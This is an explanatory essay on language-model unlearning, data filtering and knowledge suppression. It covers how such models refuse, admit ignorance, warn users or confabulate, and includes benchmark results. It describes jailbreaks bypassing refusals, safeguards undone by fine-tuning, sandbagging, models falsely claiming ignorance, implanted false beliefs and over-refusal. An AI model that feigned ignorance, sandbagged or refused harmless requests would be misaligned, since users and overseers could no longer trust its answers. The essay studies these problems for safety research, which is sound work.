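# Can a Language Model Behave Safely on a Topic It Has Been Trained Not to Know?

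## What does it mean for a model not to know a topic, and what should it do when asked?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Developers build one in two stages. In pretraining, they feed it a vast amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjust its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to improve its predictions. Nearly all of the model's knowledge of subjects such as chemistry, law or football comes from this stage. In post-training, developers use far less text to shape how the model responds to people. The model learns to answer a question when it might otherwise have continued the text of the question, and to refuse some requests.

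Some of what a model learns in pretraining is dual-use knowledge, which serves both legitimate work and serious harm. In virology, for example, a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker may need the same facts. Developers usually train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past the refusals. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argued that removing the dangerous knowledge would be a stronger safeguard, because even a jailbroken model could not reveal it.

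That argument covers what a model can reveal, but not how it will act when someone asks about the missing topic. Most of the people who ask will be students, worried parents or safety officers. To refuse the right requests and warn of a danger, the model seems to need some of the facts that the developer removed.

### Three routes to not knowing

Researchers call the topic a developer wants removed the forget domain, and everything the model should still know the retain domain. There are three ways to separate the two, and they differ greatly in what they leave in the weights.

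Data filtering removes text on a topic from the pretraining data, so the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for biology relevant to biological weapons, training several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Their filter first searched each document for keywords from a list. Any document containing at least two could go on to a small classifier, which judged whether the text as a whole was about the hazardous subject. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the keywords had caught, about 8% of the pretraining set.

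A filtered model has little or no knowledge of the topic to recover. O'Brien and colleagues later trained their filtered models on some 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the material they had withheld, and the models still resisted learning it over 10,000 training steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes filtering as effective against some unwanted capabilities but lists expense, filtering errors and damage to data quality as difficulties. A developer must also choose the topic in advance, because changing it later means pretraining again.

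Unlearning starts from a finished model and changes its weights so that it no longer shows knowledge it had. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, give the common form of the objective, which in simplified notation is

L = E_forget[ℓ_f] + λ · E_retain[ℓ_r]

The first term is an average over text from the forget domain, and training lowers it by making the model perform worse, or at least differently, on that text. The second term penalises any loss of ordinary ability on the retain domain. The number λ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. Methods differ mainly in ℓ_f. Some scramble the model's internal response to the forbidden text, while others train the model to reply that it doesn't know.

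Researchers disagree about how much knowledge unlearning leaves in a model's weights, but the evidence increasingly suggests that some remains. Li and colleagues tested their own method with probes, simple classifiers trained to detect what a model's internal activations encode. The probes recovered the answers only slightly more often than chance, which the team took as a sign that the knowledge had been removed. Retraining is a stricter test. *SHRED* (2026), which proposes its own unlearning method, compared unlearned models with one that had never seen the forgotten material, a set of facts about invented authors. After further training on just 40 of the forgotten examples, the never-taught model's score on the whole set rose by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Models that had undergone two well-known unlearning methods rose by 0.47 and 0.67, although both had started near zero. These larger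 gains suggest that the unlearned models still held some of the knowledge. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) likewise found that supposedly erased knowledge persisted in the weights and resurfaced after further training, even on other subjects.

*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, sorts the possible results of unlearning by depth. The shallowest methods only stop the model from expressing the knowledge under ordinary prompting. Deeper methods weaken the model's internal representations of it. True forgetting would make the model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set, and none of the methods reviewed achieves this.

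The last route is suppression, in which the developer trains the model not to express knowledge that stays in its weights. Ordinary refusal training is the familiar example. In practice, suppression is hard to separate from unlearning, because an unlearning method that fails to remove knowledge only suppresses it. O'Brien and colleagues compared their filtered models with models treated by circuit breaking, a post-training technique that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. The two safeguards worked about equally well on ordinary tests of biothreat knowledge. The team then trained both sets of models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles with no particular connection to biological weapons. The circuit-breaking safeguard quickly stopped working, while the filtered models showed no more biothreat knowledge than before.

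A user chatting with either model beforehand could probably not have told them apart. But the difference may affect behaviour as well as security. A model that still holds the facts could in principle use them to identify why a request is dangerous, whereas a filtered model would have to rely on whatever general knowledge the filter let through.

### What a good answer requires

Reasoning correctly about a forbidden topic takes several abilities, and a model may lose some of them while keeping others. Suppose a developer has removed a model's knowledge of how household chemicals react with each other.

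The model should first be able to recognize that a question belongs to the forget domain, which may require very little knowledge of that domain. The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* identifies documents about dangerous biology fairly well, though it contains no biology beyond the words themselves. Similarly, a model that no longer knows chemistry could still associate "bleach" and "fumes" with a subject it should be careful about.

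Separating harmful questions from harmless ones within the domain is harder. Diluting bleach with water is routine and mixing it with an ammonia cleaner is dangerous, but questions about the two look almost the same. A model that can't tell them apart must either answer both or refuse both, and refusing the harmless one is over-refusal. Refusal selectivity is the degree to which a model refuses hazardous questions without also refusing similar harmless ones. O'Brien and colleagues had the same problem with their filter, because keywords alone flagged too much harmless text. To reduce the false positives, they had to train their classifier on documents labelled by experts, including examples of the hazardous material. In this case, at least, the classifier learned the finer distinction from exposure to the subject.

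A model should also be honest about what it doesn't know. If it doesn't know whether two products are safe together, it should say so and not make up an answer. Gu and colleagues count a response as dishonest if the model confidently reconstructs the forgotten knowledge or fabricates a substitute for it, or if it says it doesn't know and then abandons that position when the user rephrases the question.

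Not knowing an answer doesn't by itself make a model admit its ignorance. When *SHRED* asked for the birth date of one of its invented authors, a model that had never seen the answer gave a wrong date without any sign of doubt. It had just been trained on 3,600 questions about other invented authors, which made it likely to follow the same pattern. *SHRED* counts the invented answer as a success because it matches what a truly ignorant model would produce. Gu and colleagues would count it as a failure because a plausible falsehood leaves the user worse off than an admission of ignorance. The disagreement is about the goal. The first standard may be enough for someone who wants proof that a record has gone, but the second seems right for questions where a wrong answer can put a person in hospital.

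Saying "I don't know" also differs from saying "I won't help with that", though the two may sound alike. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, looked for the difference inside six models of ordinary size. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In each set, one prompt called for a refusal because the thing asked about didn't exist or couldn't be known, another called for a refusal because the request was unsafe, and each of these had a matching answerable prompt. They then measured how the model's internal state differed between each refusal and its answerable match.

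The two shifts pointed in broadly the same direction, with a peak similarity of 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 would mean identical. A probe trained to detect safety refusals also detected refusals for lack of knowledge with 80% to 86% accuracy, but a probe trained to detect refusals for lack of knowledge detected safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, where chance is 50%. This hints that learning to recognise the limits of its knowledge doesn't teach a model to recognise danger. It is only a hint, because a probe measures what the activations encode and not what the model will do, and none of the six models had had a topic removed.

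The fourth ability is warning, which probably matters most to ordinary users because they often don't realise that there is anything to ask. Somebody who wants a cleaner bathroom floor will not mention toxic gas, so the model has to bring it up. Li and colleagues had this sort of use in mind when they concentrated on offensive knowledge, reasoning that removing defensive knowledge such as biosafety protocols could block beneficial uses. But the same fact can be both offensive and defensive. Knowing that two cleaners react to give off a poisonous gas can help someone make the gas or avoid making it. In Li and colleagues' experiments, unlearning left knowledge of college biology mostly intact but sharply reduced knowledge of introductory virology and computer security, which they had hoped to keep.

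Finally, people use models to judge other people's text or plans. A moderator may want to know whether a post about home-made cleaners is dangerous, or a laboratory manager whether a protocol lacks a precaution. The user supplies much of the relevant material, which may make up for what the model doesn't know. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could answer questions about dangerous biology well enough when a passage containing the answer was in the prompt. But finding an answer in a passage is easier than noticing that something is missing from a plan.

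### Recognising a hazard and refusing to help

Safety tests often fail to separate whether a response shows awareness of the danger from whether it gives the help requested. *Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026) assesses the two separately. It studies models that take images as well as text, but its method can also be applied to text alone. A separate model judges each response twice, once on whether it names, describes, alludes to or warns about the specific hazard, and once on whether it withholds the substantive help the user wanted. The two verdicts give four possible outcomes.

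A user might ask how much ammonia cleaner to add to a bucket of bleach to remove a stubborn stain. Mixing the two produces toxic chloramine gas.

| Outcome | Shows awareness of the hazard | Gives the help requested | A reply of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine refusal | Yes | No | Declines to suggest an amount, explains that the mixture releases a toxic gas, and recommends using one product alone |
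| Informed compliance | Yes | Yes | Mentions the gas, then suggests an amount anyway |
| Blind refusal | No | No | Says only that it cannot help with the request |
| Deflection | No | Yes | Treats the question as ordinary cleaning advice and never mentions the gas |

The model avoids recommending the mixture in both a blind refusal and a genuine one, and a test that only counts refusals would score them the same. But the user learns to keep the bottles apart only from the genuine refusal. Someone who gets a blind refusal learns only that the chatbot was unhelpful, and may mix them anyway.

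Deflection covers a wide range of replies that show no awareness of the danger. The name suits a reply that drifts into advice about mopping technique, but the category would also include one that gives a quantity.

Removing a model's knowledge of a hazard would seem to rule out the top half of the table, since a model can hardly name a gas it doesn't know about. Which outcomes remain possible depends on how much general caution the model keeps. A model could know nothing about chloramine but still have learned that mixing cleaning products is risky, and a lenient judge might count that as recognizing the hazard.

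The grid has no good place for another decent reply, in which the model says that it doesn't know whether the two products are safe together and that the user should check the labels before mixing anything. Judged strictly, this is a blind refusal, because it gives no amount and shows no awareness of the particular danger. But it is honest and would probably keep the user safe. It may be the best reply available to a model that doesn't know the relevant chemistry, so a high rate of blind refusals needs a closer look before anyone calls it a failure.

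The grid also applies only when the request is dangerous. If the user instead asks which products should never be mixed with bleach, the warning answers the question, and the model would be wrong to withhold it.

Standard tools classify responses differently. *WildGuard* (2024), which provides an automatic judge of refusals, counts a flat refusal as a refusal whether or not it comes with an explanation, so it doesn't separate genuine refusals from blind ones. It counts help as compliance, with or without warnings or disclaimers. These categories are reasonable for finding out whether a model complied, but they discard evidence about whether it recognized the danger. The terminology isn't settled either. *Blind Refusal* (2026) uses its title phrase differently, for a model's refusal to help people get around a rule when the model hasn't considered whether the rule is just.

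### The usual test, and what its scores miss

Most research on removing dangerous knowledge measures success with WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, which Li and colleagues published in 2024. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, each with four options, so random guessing scores 25%. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) counts 1,273 questions on biosecurity, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemical security.

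WMDP measures hazardous knowledge by proxy, because a public list of dangerous questions would itself be dangerous. The experts who wrote it asked about precursors of a hazardous capability, closely related knowledge, or components that do little on their own. Other specialists then checked the questions for sensitive content. To test the proxy, Li and colleagues used 122 biology questions that they had held back as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about the same on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which is fair support for the proxy as a measure of knowledge.

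A typical result pairs a WMDP score with one on MMLU, a broad examination of academic subjects. Li and colleagues' unlearning method lowered the WMDP scores of a model called Zephyr-7B from 65.5% to 29.3% in biology and from 42.9% to 24.9% in cybersecurity, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. Researchers still report success this way. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026), for example, compares WMDP accuracy with MMLU accuracy.

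Such figures don't measure how the model behaves in conversation. The standard procedure compares the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D, and takes the most probable letter as its answer. The model doesn't write a reply, so it can't refuse, warn anyone, or say that it doesn't know.

A high score doesn't prove knowledge either. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. Their own unfiltered model, trained only until it reached about 50%, did barely better. They therefore built two versions of the test that are harder to pass by guessing. The first drops every question that three other models all guessed correctly from the options alone, which leaves 868. The second, with 1,076 questions, never shows the model the options together and instead measures the probability it assigns to each answer separately.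 Li and colleagues point out that even real knowledge doesn't necessarily make a model dangerous, because it may lack the reasoning ability to put the facts together.

Low scores are just as ambiguous. The model may have lost the knowledge, or it may be sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability. The training may also have damaged more than it was meant to. *SHRED* compared the cybersecurity questions with the documents that researchers use to unlearn them, and found that only 46% of the correct answers shared even one substantial word with the documents. It inspected five of these matches and judged one to reflect common knowledge and four to be coincidence. From that it estimates that the documents could have taught a model the answers to only 10% to 15% of the questions. The estimate is rough because the sample is so small. Still, if most of the questions test things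 that the documents never covered, a method that lowers the score to chance must be disrupting the model's wider knowledge of computing.

An unlearned model that chooses "I don't know" on a multiple-choice test may be responding to the option's position rather than admitting ignorance. When Gu and colleagues added this option, some unlearned models chose it very often. The researchers then replaced its text with an irrelevant sentence about liking the weather in California, but kept it in the same position. A model that had been admitting ignorance should have stopped choosing it. Some models continued to choose it, and their rate fell towards chance only when the researchers shuffled the order of the answers.

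## What does an unlearned model say about the topic it has forgotten?

Ordinary questions to a chatbot aren't multiple choice, so the model has to write its own answer. Gu and colleagues show how this can go wrong with the example of Vioxx, a painkiller that its manufacturer withdrew because of severe risks to the heart and blood vessels. After one common unlearning method, the model gave a fluent but made-up description of the drug, and after another it repeated meaningless symbols, without saying in either case that it lacked information.

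Gu and colleagues use Vioxx as an example of knowledge that a developer ought to remove. The example is awkward for supporters of unlearning because the most useful fact about the drug is why it was withdrawn. A patient who finds an old packet needs that fact, and an unlearned model that invents a description of the drug may well leave it out.

### What each method trains a model to do

Most unlearning methods combine a forget loss, ℓ_f, with a retain loss, ℓ_r. The retain loss is usually the ordinary prediction loss on harmless text, or a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. The forget loss varies more, and in two of the three main families it doesn't specify what the model should write in place of the forgotten answer.

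RMU, which Li and colleagues published together with the WMDP benchmark, works on the model's internal activations. In simplified notation, its forget loss for a passage is

ℓ_f = average over tokens t of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

Here h(t) is the list of numbers that represents token t at one chosen layer, u is a random direction, and c sets how far to push the activations in that direction. Training moves the activations for all forbidden text towards the same arbitrary point, so the later layers receive little usable information about the subject.

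RMU leaves the model's other abilities almost intact. In Gu and colleagues' tests, the model answered 1,597 general-knowledge questions correctly after unlearning, compared with 1,591 before. This is probably why its answers contain made-up facts. It can still write good English and follow the rough form of a description of a medicine, and post-training has taught it to answer questions. Nothing in the RMU loss discourages answering, so the model completes the description without the facts.

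Gradient-ascent methods lower the probability of the forbidden text directly. Ordinary training raises the probability that a model assigns to a passage, and the simplest form of gradient ascent does the reverse. It maximises −log p, where p is that probability. This quantity has no upper limit and keeps growing as p approaches zero, so training can always gain by pushing further. Negative preference optimization, or NPO, is a more cautious relative with the forget loss

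ℓ_f = (2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where p₀ is the probability that a frozen copy of the original model assigns to the same text, and β controls how the penalty changes with the ratio.

NPO's loss shrinks to zero as p becomes small relative to p₀, and the pressure to lower p further fades with it. This seems to contradict Gu and colleagues' argument that NPO inherits the limitless growth of gradient ascent. Still, the NPO model they tested had certainly collapsed. It answered only 53 of the general-knowledge questions correctly and scored zero for following instructions. Under either method, a model can lower the forbidden text's probability by making any other token more likely, even a senseless one. Gu and colleagues found that their gradient-ascent models placed extreme confidence in a few rare or irrelevant tokens, and a model in that state will tend to repeat them.

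The third family does specify a reply. The developer trains the model to answer questions about the topic with stock phrases such as "I don't know". The model only has to learn to link such questions to these phrases, so it can keep the knowledge. Gu and colleagues found that this tuning raised one model's refusal rate on forbidden questions from 6% to 15%, while its multiple-choice accuracy on the topic fell only from 71.1% to 70.7%.

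The stock phrases in that experiment also mixed ignorance with unwillingness. They included "I'm not able to discuss topics related to biological warfare or bioterrorism", which doesn't show what the model knows. The software counted apologies and statements of inability as refusals, along with admissions of ignorance. So when Gu and colleagues report that a model "rejected" a question, the model may have said either that it didn't know or that it wouldn't help.

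### How often the models admit ignorance

In a study published at the ACL computational linguistics conference in July 2026, Gu and colleagues call unlearning honest only if the model has really lost the knowledge and consistently says so. The model must also remain useful and honest on everything it should still know.

They applied these conditions to nine existing methods, using the biology part of WMDP and mainly Zephyr-7B, a small open model. For the open-ended test, they removed the answer options from about 1,200 questions. If the model declined a question, they asked whether it was really sure that it didn't know, telling it to answer only yes or no. They counted a "yes" or another refusal as standing by the first answer.

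The table gives results for the original model, for RMU, and for BLUR, a variant of RMU designed to better preserve the model's other abilities. It also gives results after the researchers added either "I don't know" tuning or their own method, ReVa. The last column is the second figure divided by the first.

| Model | Declined when first asked | Declined both times | Share of refusals that held |
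|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.9% | 1.5% | 83% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% | 14% |
| RMU with "I don't know" tuning | 63.4% | 26.2% | 41% |
| RMU with ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% | 75% |
| BLUR | 8.8% | 6.6% | 76% |
| BLUR with ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% | 98% |

RMU made the model slightly less likely to decline a question, even though it removed most of the model's ability to answer correctly. A low refusal rate was reasonable for the original model, which chose the right option on about 65% of the multiple-choice questions, but not for the RMU model. Refusal rates stayed poor for RMU and the gradient-ascent methods even when the researchers instructed the model to refuse whenever it didn't know the answer or wasn't confident.

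Adding "I don't know" tuning to RMU produces a model that has lost most of the knowledge and declines most of the questions, but it abandons well over half of those refusals after a single mild challenge. Gu and colleagues take this as evidence that the tuning teaches the model to say "I don't know" to certain questions without giving it any stable sense of its own ignorance.

ReVa (refusal-vector alignment) works on the activations instead. The researchers asked an RMU model 20 unanswerable questions, such as how many neurons there are in the brain of a particular John Smith from Springfield, Illinois. They instructed the model to be honest about the limits of its knowledge, recorded its internal state just before each reply, and averaged the 20 states to get a direction r associated with admitting ignorance. They then trained the model with RMU's loss, replacing the random direction u with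 r. Text about the forgotten topic now pushes the model towards the state it enters when it has no answer. The extra training took about six minutes on two graphics processors, whereas ordinary "I don't know" tuning took three and a half hours.

The result is a real improvement, and the model's general-knowledge score was almost the same as the original's. But it doesn't show that the model now examines what it knows before answering. ReVa may have only taught it to react to a subject, though one experiment counts against that explanation. When the researchers skipped RMU and applied ReVa to the original model, it declined only 2.4% of the questions and kept its accuracy of about 65%. So the refusals depend on scrambling the knowledge first. The model may be detecting the gap in its knowledge, or RMU may just make these activations easier to redirect, and the experiment doesn't show which.

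The follow-up question is also a weak test of consistency. Because "yes" counts as standing by the refusal, a model that tends to agree would do well. A longer test of ReVa used natural paraphrases over five rounds. The model declined 64% of the questions in the first round, 52% in the second and 25% in the fifth. A persistent user would therefore eventually get some kind of answer to most of the questions. Since the model has lost most of the knowledge, many of those answers will presumably be wrong.

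### "I don't know" as a multiple-choice option

Gu and colleagues replaced the text of the "I don't know" option with a sentence about the weather. Some models kept choosing that option, and all of them had undergone gradient ascent. One NPO model chose it 71.0% of the time before the swap and 71.1% afterwards.

The researchers attribute this to gradient ascent, which damaged the model's predictions by making the four ordinary answers so unlikely that the model chose the last option by default. When they shuffled the options, Zephyr's NPO version chose "I don't know" 19% of the time and the weather sentence 18%, close to the 20% expected from random choice among five.

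With the options shuffled, the original Zephyr chose "I don't know" 9.9% of the time and the weather sentence 3.7%. It chose "I don't know" less often than the unlearned models did, but it distinguished the two sentences better. Even the model with "I don't know" tuning chose that answer 22% of the time and the weather sentence 20%. On this evidence, unlearning seems to have weakened the models' already small ability to recognise their ignorance.

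ReVa didn't fix this. In the fixed-position test, both ReVa models in the table chose "I don't know" on fewer than 10% of questions, although they declined over 60% of similar questions in conversation. How often these models decline to answer depends heavily on the format of the question.

### Replacing the facts with false ones

A developer could avoid both gibberish and empty disclaimers by training the model to say something else. The best-known early attempt is *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), in which Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich tried to make a model forget the Harry Potter books by training it on plausible alternatives to the original details. Gu and colleagues object that such methods usually rely on features of narrow subjects, such as named characters, and don't extend naturally to a field as broad as biology. The methods also fail Gu and colleagues' test of honesty, because the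 substitute details are made up.

Interest in training models on false facts has grown anyway. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) suggest why in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning*. Methods that lower the probability of the original answers don't control what the model says instead, and training on refusals can make a model refuse unrelated questions. Training on false facts appears to avoid both problems. To test this, they compared seven methods of making two open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, forget what they knew about famous people.

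The main measure, the retain cost, is the accuracy lost on knowledge the model should keep divided by the accuracy lost on knowledge it should forget, so lower is better. On Llama, gradient ascent and NPO scored about 0.3, two refusal-based methods scored 0.44 and 0.54, and three methods using false facts scored between 0.61 and 1.30. At 1.30, the model loses more accuracy on the knowledge it should keep than on the knowledge it should forget. The methods ranked in much the same order on Mistral.

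NPO did far better in this comparison than in Gu and colleagues' study. On Llama, it cut accuracy on the forgotten people from 92% to 35% and left accuracy on other knowledge at 73%. Forgetting a person is a much smaller task than forgetting a field of biology, and Gu and colleagues tested an NPO model they had downloaded already trained. Evidently, NPO can make a model produce repeated symbols if training goes too far, but it does not always do so.

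Part of the damage from false facts comes from contradictions among them. If a developer generates each false passage separately, the novelist Stephen King may be born in Beijing in one and in Tokyo in another. Ye and colleagues measured the direction in which each training passage pushed the weights. Fewer than 10% of pairs of true passages pushed the weights in opposing directions, compared with nearly half of the pairs of false ones. They then built a consistent set by inventing one false profile for each person and rejecting any passage that departed from it. With this set, accuracy on the forgotten people fell to 38%, compared with 49% for the original false passages, while accuracy on other knowledge stayed at about 57%. Mixing in even 10% of the inconsistent passages removed the benefit.

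Consistency did not obviously help with the other problem, which Ye and colleagues call hallucination spillover. A model trained to give false answers about some people may start giving false answers about other things. On HaluEval, a test where higher scores mean fewer hallucinations, the original Llama scored 0.71. NPO reduced this to 0.66, while the false-fact methods reduced it to between 0.38 and 0.45. The results for Mistral were less clear. All three false-fact methods lowered its score, but the mildest lowered it only slightly more than one of the refusal-based methods did.

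O'Brien and colleagues filtered true documents about dangerous biology out of their models' training data. They had hoped that adding false ones would make the models' ignorance harder to reverse. They had another language model rewrite WMDP's collection of biology papers in two ways. One version contained errors that a non-expert wouldn't notice, and the other replaced the dangerous content with a jumble of school-level cell biology. They mixed the rewritten papers into the last stage of pretraining.

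The false documents made the models slightly slower to learn the real material later, at least on multiple-choice questions. Otherwise O'Brien and colleagues found no convincing advantage over filtering alone, and the false documents often raised the models' scores on dangerous biology. They offer two speculative explanations. Text that merely sounded like biology may have helped the models guess better on a flawed test, and rewriting each document separately may not have produced a coherent false belief. Ye and colleagues' results make the second explanation more plausible, although their models were forgetting celebrities, not virology.

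### What a false belief does to later reasoning

When developers manage to implant a coherent falsehood in a model, it can affect the model's answers to many related questions. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studied how deeply language models believe implanted facts. It counts a belief as deep if the model uses it in related tasks, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally much as it does things it learned normally.

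Their most successful technique, synthetic document finetuning, trains a model on tens of thousands of generated articles, textbook pages and other documents that treat the falsehood as true. A long description of a world in which it is true keeps the documents consistent. One falsehood was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. In some tests, without mentioning this claim, the researchers asked the model to write software for a smart oven, describe safety procedures for a commercial bakery, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They then checked whether its answers fitted an oven at 450°F. For most of the 24 false facts they tried on Llama 3.3 70B, the model used the falsehood in such tasks.

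When Slocum and colleagues showed the models text containing the false claim and asked what was wrong with it, the models usually missed the error unless the claim was absurd. Telling a model that it had just trained on something false, and should answer from common sense, lowered its belief in the claim only slightly. More reasoning didn't help much either. In one case, a model recalled that 350°F was the common advice, weighed it against the false figure of 450°F, and chose 450°F. In debates, the models often tried to persuade their opponent with supporting details from the invented documents.

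Trained beliefs were less robust when the claim was flatly implausible. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Such a model might give a dangerous answer in one conversation and correct the same mistake in another.

None of these experiments implanted a false belief about a hazard to protect the public, but doing so could endanger people. Suppose a developer wants to stop people making toxic gas at home and teaches a model the false claim that bleach and ammonia neutralise each other. The model would give bad advice to someone trying to make the gas, but also to a cleaner asking how to deal with a spill. If the belief were as deep as the one about cakes, it could also appear in a safety leaflet or a product label, and the model might defend it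 to a user who had doubts. An unlearned model that had only lost the fact would at least have no reason to argue that the mixture is safe.

A deep false belief may also make a model worse at telling real things from invented ones in general. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, asked models whether various things were real or fictional, and compared the probability of the answer "real" for genuine things with its probability for invented ones. Models trained on documents about a single false fact lost much of their ability to tell the two apart. Their scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the damage.

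Teaching a model a consistent false version of virology would also be difficult in practice. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 synthetic documents to implant a single false fact, along with an equal number of ordinary web pages to keep the model from bringing it up constantly. O'Brien and colleagues' source collection for all of dangerous biology had only about 24,000 documents. A false version of virology would need far more documents, and it would have to fit with all the true biology that the developer wanted the model to keep.

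### Is a wrong answer a lie?

The title of Gu and colleagues' paper, *Unlearners Can Lie*, makes a stronger claim than their definition of dishonesty. A lie is ordinarily a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive, but their definition mentions neither belief nor intention. It even covers a model that confidently reproduces the knowledge it was supposed to forget. Such a model has failed to forget, but it is strange to call it dishonest, since its answer may be true and it may really know it.

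The case for the broader definition is that users can't see a model's beliefs or intentions, if it has any. They see a confident answer and may act on it. Someone deciding whether to take an old painkiller faces the same risk even if the model made up the description innocently. Researchers can also count the answers that meet this definition.

But it groups together replies with different causes. The RMU model that invents a description of Vioxx has probably lost the true one, so it has nothing to conceal. Doctors use the word confabulation for something similar in patients with memory loss, who fill the gaps with invented events without realising it. A string of repeated symbols asserts nothing, so it can hardly be a lie on any definition.

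A model that outputs "I don't know" and then picks the right answer from a list comes closer to lying, because its statement about itself is false. Even then, the simplest explanation is that it learned in training to produce that phrase when the subject comes up. Calling this deliberate concealment would require evidence that the model uses its knowledge to decide what to hide.

Implanted beliefs are harder to classify, so researchers have looked for signs that models internally represent them as false. Sutradhar and Roger used a tool that translates a model's activations into words, and counted words such as "false" and "wrong". In an ordinary model, these words appeared more strongly when it processed a false statement. In a model trained on documents about one false fact, they still did so for other false facts but not for that one, which makes its errors about that fact look like honest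 mistakes. The evidence from Slocum and colleagues is more mixed. A standard truth probe classified most of their implanted facts as true, but in a smaller model, a probe trained specifically to find implanted falsehoods picked out most of them, though not the most plausible. The researchers caution that a detectable difference needn't mean disbelief, because the training documents may leave their own traces.

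If anyone is deceiving users in such a case, it is the developer, who knows the truth and has trained the model to tell them something else. That might be defensible if every user were an attacker, but the same model also answers students and patients. The repair method ReVa can push a model that has lost a fact towards admitting the loss, but a model with a well-implanted false belief has no gap to admit and will probably answer as confidently as it does about true things.

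## Can it still give warnings and answer harmless questions close to the topic?

Developers want an unlearned model to fail on the forget domain but still answer harmless questions close to it. A model that has unlearned dangerous biology should still explain what a vaccine does, and one that has unlearned the chemistry of toxic gases should still tell a cleaner which products to keep apart. But a warning often contains the same fact an attacker would need.

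### What a warning has to contain

Suppose a user has just bleached the bathroom floor and asks whether to go over it with an ammonia cleaner. A useful reply has to cover what is dangerous, under what conditions, and what to do. The last column of the table lists what a model could still say if a developer had removed everything it knew about how household chemicals react. The entries in that column come from reasoning, not from a test.

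| Part of the warning | What the user needs to know | What the model could still say |
|---|---|---|
| What is dangerous | Bleach and ammonia react to release toxic chloramine gas | At most, that some cleaning products are dangerous together |
| Under what conditions | The gas can form on a floor still wet with bleach, not only in a bucket, and it builds up in a closed room | That a small room needs fresh air |
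| What to do | Rinse the floor well and use one product alone. If there are already fumes, leave the room and call a poison helpline, or an ambulance if breathing is difficult | Most of it, because advice about fumes hardly depends on the particular gas |

The model retains the practical advice best, but it will give that advice only if it detects signs of danger in the question, and without the first fact it will detect very few.

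No method, however precise, could remove that fact for an attacker and keep it for the cleaner. In other subjects, the warning is easier to separate from the dangerous knowledge. A laboratory manager needs to know that a virus spreads through the air, which is very different from knowing how to grow or alter it. A developer could in principle remove such procedures and keep the warnings, if the method were precise enough.

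### Why forgetting spreads

Linear regression shows the basic problem. The model predicts a number by multiplying an input x by a set of weights w. To make the prediction worse for a forgotten example x_f, gradient ascent moves the weights along x_f by some amount a:

w → w + a·x_f

The prediction for any other example x_q then changes by a·(x_f · x_q). The change is zero if the two examples have nothing in common and large if they are similar. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) proves a similar result by comparing unlearned models with models retrained without the forgotten data. The unnecessary damage is concentrated in examples that the model represents similarly to the forgotten ones.

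Harmful and harmless texts about the same subject are close together in this sense. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, gives three reasons. The texts share vocabulary and phrasing. A model's early and middle layers represent them similarly, and the differences appear mainly in later layers. Ronchetti also argues that models store more features than they have dimensions, so a change aimed at one concept disturbs others.

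Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, measured the overlap between dangerous and harmless biology in Llama 3.1 8B. They found the main directions in which the model's activations vary when it reads dangerous text. The strongest directions corresponded to broad terms such as "virus", "RNA" and "outbreaks", and to very common English words, while only the weaker ones corresponded to specialised material. The 50 strongest also accounted for 36% of the variation when the model read harmless text from the same field. Yet four common unlearning methods each made between 33% and 41% of their analysed weight changes in those 50 directions.

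Unlearning also damages knowledge outside the topic being removed. *PreUnlearn* (2026) found the most damage on the forget set (the data the model is trained to forget), less on other knowledge in the same domain, and the least, but still some, in distant domains.

### Knowledge holes

In *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (NeurIPS, 2025), Ko, Just and colleagues looked for damage that standard tests miss. They define a knowledge hole as a valid question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, even though the forgotten text doesn't contain the answer.

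They generated questions in two ways. In the first, a language model picked keywords from the forgotten text and wrote a general, safe question about each. For example, a passage about poisoning that mentions sugar-coated pills could lead to a question about how drug makers use them. In the second, they used reinforcement learning to train another language model to write questions that the unlearned model would fail. The question-writing model earned the highest score when the unlearned model answered a valid question with gibberish, and it earned a bonus for variety. A filter then removed invalid questions and any that the forgotten text could help to answer.

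The team tested RMU on a Zephyr-7B model that had unlearned dangerous biology. They tested three other methods on Mistral-7B, using 50 harmful examples on subjects such as drug abuse and weapons. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant an incomplete or unintelligible answer.

| Unlearning method | Keyword questions scoring 1 | Searched questions scoring 1 | MMLU before and after |
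|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 45.7% | 98.7% | 58.5%, 57.4% |
| Gradient ascent, with a penalty for changing other answers | 75.2% | 89.4% | 53.5%, 51.6% |
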